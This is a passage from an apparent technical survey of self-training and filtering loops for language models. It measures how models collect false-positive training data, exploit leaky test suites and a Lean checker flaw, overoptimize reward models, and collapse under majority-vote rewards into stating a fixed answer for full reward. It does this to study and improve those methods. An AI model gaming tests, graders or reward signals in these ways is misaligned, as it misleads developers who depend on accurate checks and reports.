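These cases all concern the first condition, that the filter separates good outputs from bad ones. An answer check separates them much less well when the model has already seen the answer.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A random guess on a question with five options is right 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues add that a simple shortcut, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, is right about 30% of the time without any reasoning.

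A rough calculation shows how many accepted rationales this affects. It assumes that a model reasons soundly on some questions, always getting them right, and guesses at random on the rest. If 36.6% of its answers are correct, it reasons soundly on 20.8% of questions, and 43% of its accepted rationales come from guesses. If 72.5% are correct, the share from guesses falls to 9%. If the model uses the 30% shortcut instead of guessing at random, the shortcut produces 74% of accepted rationales in the first case and 16% in the second.

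In this simple picture, training data improves as the acceptance rate rises, because the model guesses less often while its chance of guessing right stays the same. The risk is therefore higher in the early rounds, and higher still for questions with two options. Zelikman and colleagues say that such settings yield many poor rationales and that filtering them out is an open problem.

They also tried raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's outputs more random, to collect more accepted rationales without hints. More of the correct answers then came with incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse than those from the ordinary loop without hints. On the addition task, where the model writes out its working digit by digit, the working became meaningless and the model stopped improving. A developer who raised the temperature between rounds would break the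 third condition, and possibly the second (stable error rates), because the mix of sound and unsound solutions would change.

Harder questions have a similar effect. Koh and colleagues found that over ten rounds of ordinary STaR, the model trains on some easy questions 10 to 13 times and on some hard ones only once or twice. When they shifted the sampling towards hard questions, flawed reasoning among accepted rationales increased by an average of 9% across four datasets, based on GPT-4o's grading of 100 rationales per method on each dataset. Average test accuracy fell from 75.9% to 68.3%. Their final method, which mixes in easier questions while the model is weak, reached 77.8%.

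Flawed solutions can be common even when the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. Zhang's stricter filter rejected 34% of the GSM8K solutions that had correct final answers. Some of these may be valid, because one of the filter's checks matches quantities by name and flags large changes between distant steps, which can happen in correct working. Zhang's manual audit of 100 rejected solutions suggests that such false alarms are rare, at 1.8% to 3.5% depending on the run. The filter can also miss errors, because a solution passed the arithmetic check automatically if it contained no arithmetic that the program could read.

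### Weak models, hard problems and large sampling budgets

Rao and colleagues explain with Bayes' rule why false positives pile up on hard problems. If the filter accepts every good output, so that the TPR is 1, the chance that an accepted output is bad is

(1 − p) · FPR / (p + (1 − p) · FPR)

where p is the model's true accuracy on the problem. With an FPR of 5%, this is 5% when the model solves the problem half the time, 49% when it solves it one time in twenty, and 83% when it solves it one time in a hundred. A weak model therefore collects worse training data than a strong one, even with the same filter.

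The number of samples per problem, N, does not appear in the formula, but it determines which problems contribute to the training set. A problem whose first accepted solution appears on the sixteenth attempt would have contributed nothing if the model had made only eight attempts, and the fifteen failures before it suggest that p is low.

To make this exact, Rao and colleagues begin by treating all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then update on the observation that only the Nth attempt passed. Working through their integral, the expected chance that the accepted solution is bad comes to

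N · FPR / (1 + N · FPR)

| Attempts needed for the first pass | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pass is false, with an FPR of 5% | 9% | 17% | 29% | 44% | 62% | 76% |

These figures apply only to problems where a single attempt passed. In a real pipeline most accepted solutions come from easier problems, so the overall share of false positives is lower.

Rao and colleagues tested the prediction on solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Three mathematicians with doctorates marked 100 accepted solutions in each of three groups, without knowing which group each came from. They judged 28% to be false positives on problems where the first two attempts included a pass and a fail, 35% where the first pass came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% where it came between the fifth and eighth. Two judge models ranked the groups in the same order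 but found far fewer false positives, 13% and 24% in the hardest group. The calculation assumes the same FPR for every problem. An FPR of about 19% fits the first group and predicts 49% to 61% false positives in the last, so the measured 49% is at the low end of the predicted range.

The harm these false positives do to training is less clear. Rao and colleagues used preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of one accepted and one rejected solution. With 16 samples per problem, the Llama model's average score fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth, while with two samples per problem it reached 21.7%. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, 16 samples gave the best result of any method, 57.8%. When the researchers fixed the training set at 5,000 pairs, the Llama model scored 21.3% or 21.4% regardless of the number of samples per problem.

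They also replaced the answer with "0" for a fifth of the problems. With 16 samples, the model found a solution matching the false answer on 28.1% of the samples they counted, compared with 4.3% with two samples. Yet the run with two samples did worse, falling to 12.7% after four rounds, while the run with 16 ended at 19.1%. Drawing more samples lets in more false positives, but having too few examples can do more damage.

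The third condition for interpreting an acceptance rate includes the sampling budget. If a developer goes from 4 samples per problem to 16, more problems will have an accepted solution even if the model has not changed, and the additional solutions are the least trustworthy.

### ReST-EM: steady gains in training, stalled gains on tests

Singh and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, applied ReST-EM, a simplified loop that uses no hints, to Google's PaLM 2 models. In each round the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory coding tasks from the APPS dataset. The filter kept math solutions whose answers matched the answer key and programs that passed the test cases. To stop easy problems from dominating, the training set included at most 10 solutions per problem. As in STaR, each round's training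 started from the original model.

Performance on the training problems rose linearly with each round, but performance on new problems did not. On MATH, most of the test improvement came in the first round. On APPS, test performance fell in the second round. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would affect APPS more because it has only about a third as many problems as MATH.

The prompts, the sampling and the filter were the same in every round, so the rising training curve probably reflects a real gain on the training problems. But the fourth condition failed partly on MATH, and completely on APPS from the second round. A developer with only the training curves would have seen steady progress on both. This is a practical concern because training accuracy takes no extra work to measure. Koh and colleagues use it to estimate their model's strength, while acknowledging that accuracy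 on separate problems would be more robust.

Other results from the same experiments are more favourable.

- **More rounds helped on MATH.** The larger model scored 41% on the test after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, so the later gains did not come just from extra data.
- **Repeated sampling improved too.** The trained model had a higher pass@k than the original at every k that Singh and colleagues tested. With a majority vote over 64 samples, its accuracy on MATH rose from 44.02% to 48.82%. If training had only made the model repeat solutions it already favoured, pass@k at large k would not have improved.
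- **Gains transferred.** Training on MATH also improved results on GSM8K. On a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, which Singh and colleagues marked by hand, the model beat every model they compared it with except GPT-4. They found no major losses on a broad set of other reasoning tasks.

Retraining from the original model seems to have helped with transfer. When Singh and colleagues continued from the latest model, APPS results were similar but results on HumanEval, another coding benchmark, were substantially worse. Koh and colleagues got better results by continuing from the latest model than by retraining from the original, with average accuracy of 79.0% rather than 73.6% on the tasks their models trained for. They did not test transfer to other tasks, so the two findings may be compatible.

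### Think, Prune, Train

A loop can also improve because the training set grows, even if the later rounds themselves add little. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) ruled this out by training on exactly 2,000 correct solutions in each GSM8K round, one per question, and replacing all of them in the next. They used no hints and continued training from the latest model.

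A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 41.9% to 57.6% on test questions over four rounds, and a 9-billion-parameter one improved from 66.4% to 82.4% over three. Because the test questions were new to the models, these gains are direct evidence on the fourth condition. The first round produced about two thirds of the smaller model's gain and nearly all of the larger model's.

Some of the improvement may come from better formatting. Costello and colleagues scored 500 test questions and required an exact match, including format. Training the smaller model on unfiltered solutions raised its score by 3.2 points, even though many of those solutions must have been wrong. Learning the expected format would account for that gain, and it would raise the filter's TPR, which breaks the second condition. Formatting can't explain the whole improvement, since training on filtered solutions added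 10.6 points in the first round. The chance of solving a problem in 20 attempts rose from 76.0% to 83.0% in that round and then stayed flat, which suggests that the later rounds mostly made the model more consistent.

Comparing filtered with unfiltered data also indicates how much the answer key contributes. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) replaced 75% of the answers in a model's self-generated data with wrong ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the data then left the model 4.4 points below where it started, instead of 1.3 points above. *OpenThoughts* (2025), by contrast, tried many ways of filtering answers and found that none beat training on all of them. But that project trained models on solutions written by other models. Imitating a more capable model can teach useful habits even when some answers are wrong, a benefit that a model doesn't get from training on its own mistakes.

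### Does checking only the answer damage the reasoning?

In Zhang's experiments, a stricter filter led to higher final accuracy than checking only the answer. Under the answer check, test accuracy peaked at 86.6% in the third round and then fell by 0.8 points, even though the filter accepted about 1,700 more solutions in the fifth round than in the first. Under the stricter filter, accuracy was still rising in the fifth round. On MATH problems, which neither run had trained on, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 51.2% under the stricter filter, compared with 46.2% under the answer check.

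Zhang also reports that, among solutions with correct answers, the share passing every step check rose over the rounds under the stricter filter and stayed flat or drifted down under the answer-only filter. The rise is weak evidence because the model was trained to pass those same checks, which makes it another case of a rising acceptance rate. The test scores are better evidence, though they come from one small model on short problems.

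Work on reinforcement learning with the same kind of reward raises a similar concern. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee that anyone can check the reasoning or that the answer depends on it. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes another problem with STaR, which is that the trained model's confidence often predicts less reliably whether it is right. The answer check can't detect this because it passes correct answers regardless of the model's confidence.

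There is also evidence that STaR improved some explanations even where the answer was already right. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The participants were 30% more likely to prefer the rationale from the trained model. They also preferred STaR's rationales to ones written by people, which Zelikman and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of getting good rationales from human writers.

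Rewarding the reasoning directly does not reliably help. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared rewarding individual steps with rewarding only the answer in small models, using just 45 questions. Rewarding steps led to more correct solutions, but also to the most long-winded reasoning. Models rewarded only for answers wrote more concisely, but their steps matched the reference solutions less well.

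*CRoS* (2026) tested several rewards meant to make a model's answer depend on its reasoning. Two of them delete reasoning steps and reward the model if its answer changes. Under these, 41% and 31% of steps were informative, compared with 52% under a plain answer reward and 54% under the paper's proposed method. Another inserts mistakes into the reasoning and also rewards a changed answer. With that reward, the model explored alternatives in 31% of steps, compared with 80% under the answer reward. Presumably a model that checks its work would notice the inserted mistake and keep its answer, so the reward discouraged checking.

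## Rejection sampling with test suites and reward models

Many tasks, such as writing a program or proving a theorem, can have several correct answers that look very different, so a filter can't check an output by comparing it with a stored answer. Developers instead run the program on test cases, have software check the proof, or train a reward model to score the text.

### How each filter lets bad outputs through

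A test suite runs a program on a few chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so a wrong program passes if none of those inputs triggers its bug. Chuyifei Zhang points out that the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time the model writes it, so these errors don't average out over training as random ones do. Zhang also cites an audit by Rajan (2026) of two public collections of coding tasks, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

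A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, so a proof that passes establishes the formal statement. But that statement may be wrong, because someone had to translate it from ordinary mathematical language. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a careless translation can turn a hard theorem into a trivial or false one. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems and found 398 defects that a machine could certify, including theorems with counterexamples and theorems whose assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a model's proof of such a theorem can pass the checker without the model doing the mathematics.

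A reward model predicts quality from features of the output, and some features are easy to change. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* gives an example from a benchmark in which models write video games and a learned judge scores the results. Replacing placeholder shapes with real artwork, without changing the game's code, raised the art score to 1.8 times its previous value, and randomly chosen artwork raised it just as much.

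### A filter that accepted 8% and one that accepted 99.9%

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* therefore leaves the judge out of training. Its filter starts each generated game in a game engine and accepts it only if the engine reports no errors. The researchers began with a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 111 reference games. In each round the model made 8 attempts at each of the 111 briefs, 888 in all. The researchers added the games that passed to the reference games and retrained from the base model. They then tested each model on 25 briefs from four genres that it had never trained on.

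| Model | Training games accepted, of 888 | New briefs: attempts that launch | New briefs: at least one launch in 32 attempts | New briefs: launches and follows the brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 67 (8%) | 8.8% | 84% | 5.0% |
| After round 1 | 123 (14%) | 13.6% | 88% | 7.4% |
| After round 2 | 186 (21%) | 30.9% | 100% | 12.4% |
| After round 3 | – | 42.2% | 100% | 14.4% |

Here the model did improve as its acceptance rate rose. The launch rate on new genres rose even faster than the acceptance rate, which rules out memorised briefs as the main explanation. The model also produced a working game for more of the briefs, so it had not just become more consistent on the easy ones. Three repeats with different random seeds showed the same increase.

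The last column comes from a judge that was not used in training. The share of attempts that launch rose almost fivefold, but the share that launch and follow the brief rose less than threefold. If the two measurements cover comparable attempts, 57% of the launching games followed their brief at the start and only 34% did at the end. The filter was nearly perfect for a developer who only wants games that run, and by that standard the model improved. The model also improved for a developer who wants games that follow the brief, but it produced many more bad outputs that pass the filter, which is filter exploitation as defined earlier.

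A control run shows that a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of a filter's value. A more lenient check, which only opened the project and closed it again, accepted 887 of the first 888 games, though only 73 of the 888 launched cleanly. The researchers trained a model on 67 games that had passed this check, 54 of which were broken. On new briefs, 8.6% of the model's games launched, no better than before the loop.

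### Why wrong passes cost more than missed ones

In the lenient run, the filter accepted a great many bad outputs. To compare the harm from these false positives with the harm from rejecting good outputs, the researchers used introductory programming problems and sampled 48 programs per problem from a 4-billion-parameter model. They used a full set of hidden tests as the ground truth.

The researchers built training sets of 944 programs each, keeping the number of programs for any given problem the same across sets. One set contained only correct programs. In another, a quarter of the programs were wrong. For a third set, they hid three quarters of each problem's correct programs, as if the filter had wrongly rejected them, and filled the set from the rest. They trained eight models on each set.

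Hiding three quarters of the correct programs changed the pass rate on new problems by −0.03 points (95% interval −0.74 to +0.63). Making wrong programs a quarter of the training set lowered the pass rate by 1.58 points (95% interval 0.95 to 2.23). Splitting a 25% error rate evenly between the two mistakes lowered it by 0.87 points, and the expected drop from the wrong programs alone was 0.79.

In offline filtering, accepting a wrong program does more harm than rejecting a correct one. When the filter rejects a correct program, another correct program for the same problem replaces it, and the model learns much the same thing. The model trains on an accepted wrong program exactly as it would on a correct one, and that program also takes a correct program's place in the training data.

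Both mistakes also make the acceptance rate misleading. Rejecting three quarters of the good outputs cuts the rate steeply but did almost no harm here, while accepting more bad outputs raises the rate even though it makes the training data worse.

Rejecting correct programs does this little harm only when the model produces many of them for each problem. If a filter accepts each correct program with probability 0.25, independently of the others, a problem with 12 correct samples yields at least one accepted program 97% of the time. With four correct samples that drops to 68%, and with one it is 25%. In an ordinary pipeline, such a filter would remove many of the hardest problems from the training set. The experiment avoided this by holding the number of programs per problem fixed.

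The gain over the starting model rose almost linearly with precision. In a larger experiment with 23 training seeds, the gain was 7.39 points when all the training programs were correct, 5.37 when three quarters were, 3.59 when half were and 1.89 when a quarter were. Drawing more samples did not make up for a weak filter. Going from 8 samples per problem to 32 added 1.62 points when the filter required every test to pass. When it accepted programs that passed at least half the tests but not all, the extra samples added 0.31 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

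Reinforcement learning reverses the order, at least during training. GRPO lowers the probability of outputs that score below the others in their group, so it penalizes a wrongly rejected program instead of just leaving it unused. The researchers tested GRPO with two filters that had the same TPR − FPR, one that missed a quarter of correct programs and one that accepted a quarter of wrong ones. Missed programs disturbed the training signal more. They also seemed to reduce performance on new problems more, by 1.90 points, but the interval ran from 5.08 points worse to 0.96 points better. The TPR − FPR threshold is therefore a poor guide to which mistakes a particular pipeline can tolerate.

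### Leaky tests that training did not exploit

A weak filter lowers the value of the data, but that doesn't mean the model will exploit the filter more and more as training continues. Chuyifei Zhang's experiment with original and additional tests, introduced earlier, is the most careful test of this so far. Zhang preregistered the main questions and criteria. By the central criterion, the average harm would count as small if models trained with the original, weaker tests ended less than 1.5 points behind those trained with the additional tests on new problems. The gap was 0.20 points, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75, which met the criterion easily.

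Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from each untrained model and measured how often programs that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. This audit predicted fairly well which problems would reward wrong programs during training. Zhang then repeated the whole experiment on two other model families.

| Model | Correlation between the audit and wrong passes in training | Wrong passes as a share of all passes, over 400 steps | Wrong passes that a manual review confirmed as real bugs |
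|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.80 | Flat | 48% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 0.81 | Falling | 45% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.70 | Flat | 63% |

In the Qwen runs, wrong programs made up 14.5% of passes in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change well within the noise. Zhang also trained the other two families for 800 steps and again found no increase in the share of wrong programs. The DeepSeek runs were precise enough to make that result convincing, but the Llama runs were probably too imprecise to detect a rise of four percentage points.

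Training could have favored wrong code, because in 12% to 14% of the groups with any passing program, every passing program was wrong and only wrong code was rewarded. But in most groups, wrong programs that passed shared the reward with correct ones. In the earlier example, errors that the filter always accepted overtook correct answers only because the filter sometimes rejected correct ones. A few easy tests seldom reject correct code, so wrong programs have little advantage over it. The same arithmetic then predicts a roughly flat share of wrong programs among those that pass, consistent with the result here.

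Zhang looked for signs that the models had learned new ways to pass the tests with wrong programs and found none. On 9 of the 11 problems with the most persistent wrong passes, the typical wrong result was already at least as common among the untrained models' wrong passes as among the trained models'. On the problem that contributed most, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the models had not settled on a single program that passed.

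The audit had flagged 77 of the 250 training problems as leaky, and outputs from training exposed leaks in 74 more. Zhang attributes the additional leaks to the small audit sample rather than to the model finding new exploits. These 74 problems had a median of 14 passing programs in the audit. If 5% of passing programs on a problem are wrong, a sample of 14 will contain none of them about half the time. The overall share of wrong passes also barely changed when Zhang added the new information, from 14.92% to 14.95%.

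This is good evidence that exploitation of a weak filter need not grow, but it covers only short Python problems and one family of tests. Longer tasks give a model more ways to take shortcuts. The models were also trained with GRPO, and incorrect solutions that pass the tests may do more damage in offline filtering. The average may also hide some harm. On new problems whose original tests were leaky, the Qwen models trained on weak tests ended 1.60 points behind the others, but in the DeepSeek runs the models trained on weak tests ended 1.39 points ahead.

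### A pass rate that peaks and collapses

Leaky tests inflated the pass rate from the start, but the failure described in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) is visible in the pass rate. Lin trained Qwen models on competitive programming with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning method, and a pass/fail grader. In one long run, a 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell nearly to zero by step 200.

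This decline can't be successful exploitation of the grader, since a model that had found a way to fool it would keep passing. Selection alone can't explain it either. As the earlier proof showed, the acceptance rate would never fall if the model exactly reproduced its accepted outputs, so the damage must come from the way training changes the weights. Lin attributes it to the model narrowing around a few brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards and losing its broader ability to write code. Consistent with this, Xiong and colleagues found that training only on accepted samples quickly made a model's outputs less varied, and that GRPO overtook this method later in training. But Lin's main experiments tracked only the pass rate, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

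The long run is a single example, and the collapses in Lin's larger experiment were milder. The 7-billion-parameter model trained there in ten consecutive stretches of 20 steps, with five random seeds. On average, the pass rate peaked at 34% within a stretch and ended at 17%. The gap was about the same with GRPO. In an earlier test, a penalty for moving too far from a reference model did not prevent collapse.

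The curve gives only a late warning, since on average 78% of the drop came in a single step. A developer who waits for a gradual decline will usually miss it. Saving copies of the model during training helps more. When Lin resumed from the best copy and ended each stretch of training three steps after the point where the previous stretch had peaked, the final pass rate averaged 22.2%, compared with 11.8% without the rule. This benefit is uncertain because only three runs used the rule and the intervals overlapped. For comparison, the untrained model had solved 25.0% of one held-out set.

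Even before the peak, a rising rate doesn't guarantee that the gains carry over to other tasks. Lin retested the final models on C++ problems and non-English prompts, and improvements in ordinary Python did not transfer consistently. Every model scored close to zero on the non-English prompts.

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* reports steady gains with another pass/fail filter. Its pipeline retrained from the base model every round and kept the 111 reference games in the training set, which presumably limited how far the model could drift. Lin's runs kept training the same weights throughout. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that these training choices explain their different results.

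### A flaw in a proof checker

Software that checks proofs can have bugs. Under certain conditions, versions of Lean before 4.20.0 could report success for a theorem that its core checker had never verified. Ammanamanchi and colleagues traced at least three supposed proofs in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's benchmark results to this flaw.

The flaw matters here because the model learned from proofs that Lean had accepted. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) calls the training loop expert iteration. The current model attempts the problems that earlier rounds left unsolved, the proofs that Lean verifies are added to the training set, and an improved model tries again. A later stage uses GRPO, with 32 attempts at each of 256 problems at a time and a reward of 1 for a verified proof and 0 otherwise. The benchmark tests ran on Lean 4.9.0, which has the flaw.

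If the training checker had the same flaw, a false proof would have entered the training set, and the pipeline would have counted the problem as solved and stopped attempting it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward." Their concern is reasonable, but false proofs in benchmark results don't show that training rewarded the flaw, or that the model used it more often as training went on.

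False passes of this kind seem to be rare but not negligible. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes an audit that recompiles every accepted proof, uses Lean to list what the theorem depends on, and rejects the proof if the list includes Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The audit removed 4 solutions at one sampling budget and 8 at another. On three other sets of problems, the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model sometimes wrote proofs that resembled the exploit, but none both compiled and relied on the placeholder. Searching for suspicious-looking text would therefore have raised false alarms that the dependency check avoids.

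Expert iteration also makes the acceptance rate hard to compare between rounds. Each round leaves out the problems the model has already solved, so the remaining ones are harder on average, and the rate can fall even as the model improves. For the GRPO stage, Ren and colleagues chose problems that were difficult but solvable for the model, so the initial pass rate depends partly on that choice.

### Reward models and scores that outrun quality

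A reward model's scores are estimates, so no single fix will remove their errors. Suppose each score is an answer's true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of eight answers will then score about 2.0 units above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.0 unit above average. The other half of the apparent gain comes from selecting an answer whose error happened to raise its score. Errors of this kind therefore exaggerate the improvement in quality but don't reverse it.

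Quality can fall if some bad answers get extremely high scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgement and training smaller ones to imitate it. As they selected harder on a smaller model's scores, the larger model's scores rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N selection, their results fitted the curve

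true score gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the original model's. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.) The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more data, held up better.

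Repeated rounds can reach the declining part of that curve even when each round draws few samples. If training made a model exactly reproduce the best of its 8 answers, choosing the best of 8 from the new model would be equivalent to choosing the best of 64 from the old one, and four rounds would be equivalent to choosing the best of 4,096. Real training falls well short of exact reproduction, but the selection still accumulates if the reward model stays the same. Replacing the reward model between rounds, as Meta did for *Llama 2* in 2023, should reduce the problem if the new one is trained on the current model's outputs.

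The acceptance rate is little help in spotting any of this. Best-of-N fixes the rate in advance. ReST, a method that Gulcehre and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced for machine translation in 2023, raises its threshold between rounds of fine-tuning on the same samples, so the share that passes falls by design.

Llama 2 also had a regression that the acceptance rate would not have shown. Meta's researchers trained the third version of the chat model only on samples from the second, and they noticed from reading its poems that it had become worse at writing rhyming lines. They treated this as forgetting, and in later rounds they used the best samples from all earlier versions. The regression could have happened even if the reward model made no mistakes, because an ability can fade when few of the latest samples use it.

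Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the "most widely used yet least documented methods" for training on preferences, and says that developers publish little about how they choose prompts and reward models. To check whether the scores are useful, he suggests training a second model, as a control, on answers picked at random from the same samples. If the model trained on the top-scoring answers does no better than the control, the reward model has added nothing on those prompts, even if its scores have risen.

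## Filters built on the model's agreement with itself

If a problem has no answer key, a filter can fall back on how consistently the model answers it. The usual method is a majority vote. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, built a reinforcement-learning loop around it:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 maths problems.
2. A program reads off the final answers and counts them. The most common answer becomes the label for that problem.
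3. Each solution that ends in that answer earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0.
4. The model takes one training step, and the updated model votes on the next batch.

The acceptance rate of this filter is the share of solutions that end in the most common answer. It measures agreement, which the training also rewards. A rate of 90% means the model gives the same answer about nine times out of ten, whether that answer is right or wrong.

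### Why voting helps, and where it leads

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A majority vote among five samples is right 68% of the time. With the percentages reversed, the vote is right only 32% of the time. Voting favors the model's most common answer, so it helps overall if that answer is right on most problems. Shafayat and colleagues found that votes were right more often than single answers on three test sets.

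When the vote on a problem is right, a voting filter accepts every correct solution and no wrong ones, so TPR − FPR is 1. When the vote is wrong, the filter rejects every correct solution and accepts the most common error, so TPR − FPR is negative. By Rad and colleagues' threshold, training should push accuracy towards 100% on problems where the vote is right and towards zero where it is wrong.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a similar result. (RLVR is short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let p be the probability that a solution to a given problem ends in the majority answer. If training fully optimised the reward from one vote, p would become

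p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the model's earlier behaviour. The formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority of 50% would grow to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. A real training step covers only part of that distance, but the end point is the same: every solution ends in the answer that was most common at the start.

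The proof assumes that the majority answer to a problem never changes and that every step makes it more probable. Under these assumptions, accuracy on the training problems settles at the accuracy of the starting model's majority votes. For example, suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70 out of 100 problems. On the other 30, it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 20% of the time. Its accuracy would settle at 70%.

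| Model | Acceptance rate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 48% |
| Always gives its original majority answer | 100% | 70% |
| Answers "0" to every problem | 100% | Close to 0% |

The theorem covers the first two rows. It explains why the gains stop, but not why a model would end up in the third row, because under its assumptions the labels never get worse. The theorem also treats each problem separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them.

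Shafayat and colleagues give a simpler argument for the third row. A model that gives the same answer to every problem always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward. They expect long training to produce such a model whenever repeating one answer is easier to learn than mathematics.

### Early gains and a sudden jump

Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on three sets of problems and tested it on recent competition problems outside those sets. On two of the sets, training on votes matched training on the true answers. On all three, the model's peak test accuracy was about twice that of the starting model. These gains were real, since the test used an answer key that was not used in training.

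The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Test accuracy there peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance of a model trained on true answers, then fell sharply just as the self-assigned reward jumped. After 1,200 steps the model answered every problem with a few incoherent words followed by the answer 1. A 14-billion-parameter model also collapsed on DAPO.

Someone watching only the acceptance rate would have mistaken the worst moment of the run for a major improvement. The collapse is both filter exploitation and judge drift. At the start, the vote would have rejected "1" as an answer to most problems. It accepted "1" later only because the model casting the votes had changed, which violates the second condition, that error rates stay stable.

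He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on DAPO. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for drifting and the number of samples per problem. Nearly every value they tried ended in decline, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They suggest that this is a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. The evidence is good for small models on this dataset, but varying four settings can't rule out a different kind of fix.

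An answer key for a small sample of problems is enough to tell when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at that point.

### Sound working, wrong answer

A collapsed model can still write coherent reasoning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions with majority-vote rewards. At step 846, on a question about preparing a sugar solution of a given strength, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. On another, about the top speed of a wheel under friction, it derived the right formula. In both cases it then gave its final answer as 0. All the sampled solutions also answered 0, so each matched the majority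 and earned full reward.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar case in mathematics. A model trained on votes simplified a nested fraction to 109/33, added the two numbers to get 142, and then gave 0 as its answer.

The vote depends only on the final answer, so a model can reach full agreement by changing that line and leaving the rest of the solution as it was. STaR had the opposite problem, since its filter accepted right answers that came from bad reasoning. Comparing the last line of working with the stated answer would expose the failure at once, but a reviewer who skimmed the working for quality could easily miss it.

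Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, try to close this gap by scoring the working as well. They point out that answering "0" to every maths problem would fool a majority vote. Their method, CoVo, splits a solution into steps and checks which of the sampled final answers is most probable under the model after each one. In correct solutions, the answer eventually given tends to become the most probable early and stay that way, while in incorrect ones the most probable answer keeps changing for longer. CoVo rewards the steadier pattern and adds a bonus for exploring less probable steps. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 51.2% on a set of competition problems, compared with 51.8% when trained on true answers.

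CoVo should penalise a solution that reaches 142 in its reasoning but then answers 0, as long as some other sample still answers 142. Once every sample answers 0, there is no other answer to compare it with, so every step counts as favouring 0 by default. The method can therefore make collapse harder to reach, but it cannot detect a complete collapse.

### Filters that score confidence

Some filters skip the vote and score how confident the model is in each word it writes. They need no final answer to compare, so they also work on open-ended text. He and colleagues compared four of these scores with majority voting, and each created its own incentive:

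- **Probability of the whole output.** This is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a shorter output scores higher. The model's answers became too brief.
- **Average uncertainty per word.** Repeating a predictable phrase lowers the average, so the model padded its answers with repetition. Two versions of this score failed in the same way.
- **Self-certainty.** This measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every possible next word as equally likely. It declined slowly, about as slowly as majority voting.

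Self-certainty did worse in other studies. Rahman and colleagues saw it collapse in every setting they tried. Their results may differ from those of He and colleagues because He and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each score. In the *Co-rewarding* experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DAPO with self-certainty scored 68.4% on a set of competition problems, down from 71.2% before training.

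He et al. also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence to see whether this ever corrects a wrong answer. In 22 cases, training only raised the model's confidence in its initial top answer. In the other three, the top answer changed, once from right to wrong.

### What a fast-rising reward predicts

Rahman and colleagues argue that the speed at which training reward rises is informative. They define saturation as the first step at which the reward comes within 1% of its maximum. In one experiment, they trained models on eight maths problems, using the true answers. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters saturated after 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on a standard test. A maths-specialised Qwen model half its size took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points.

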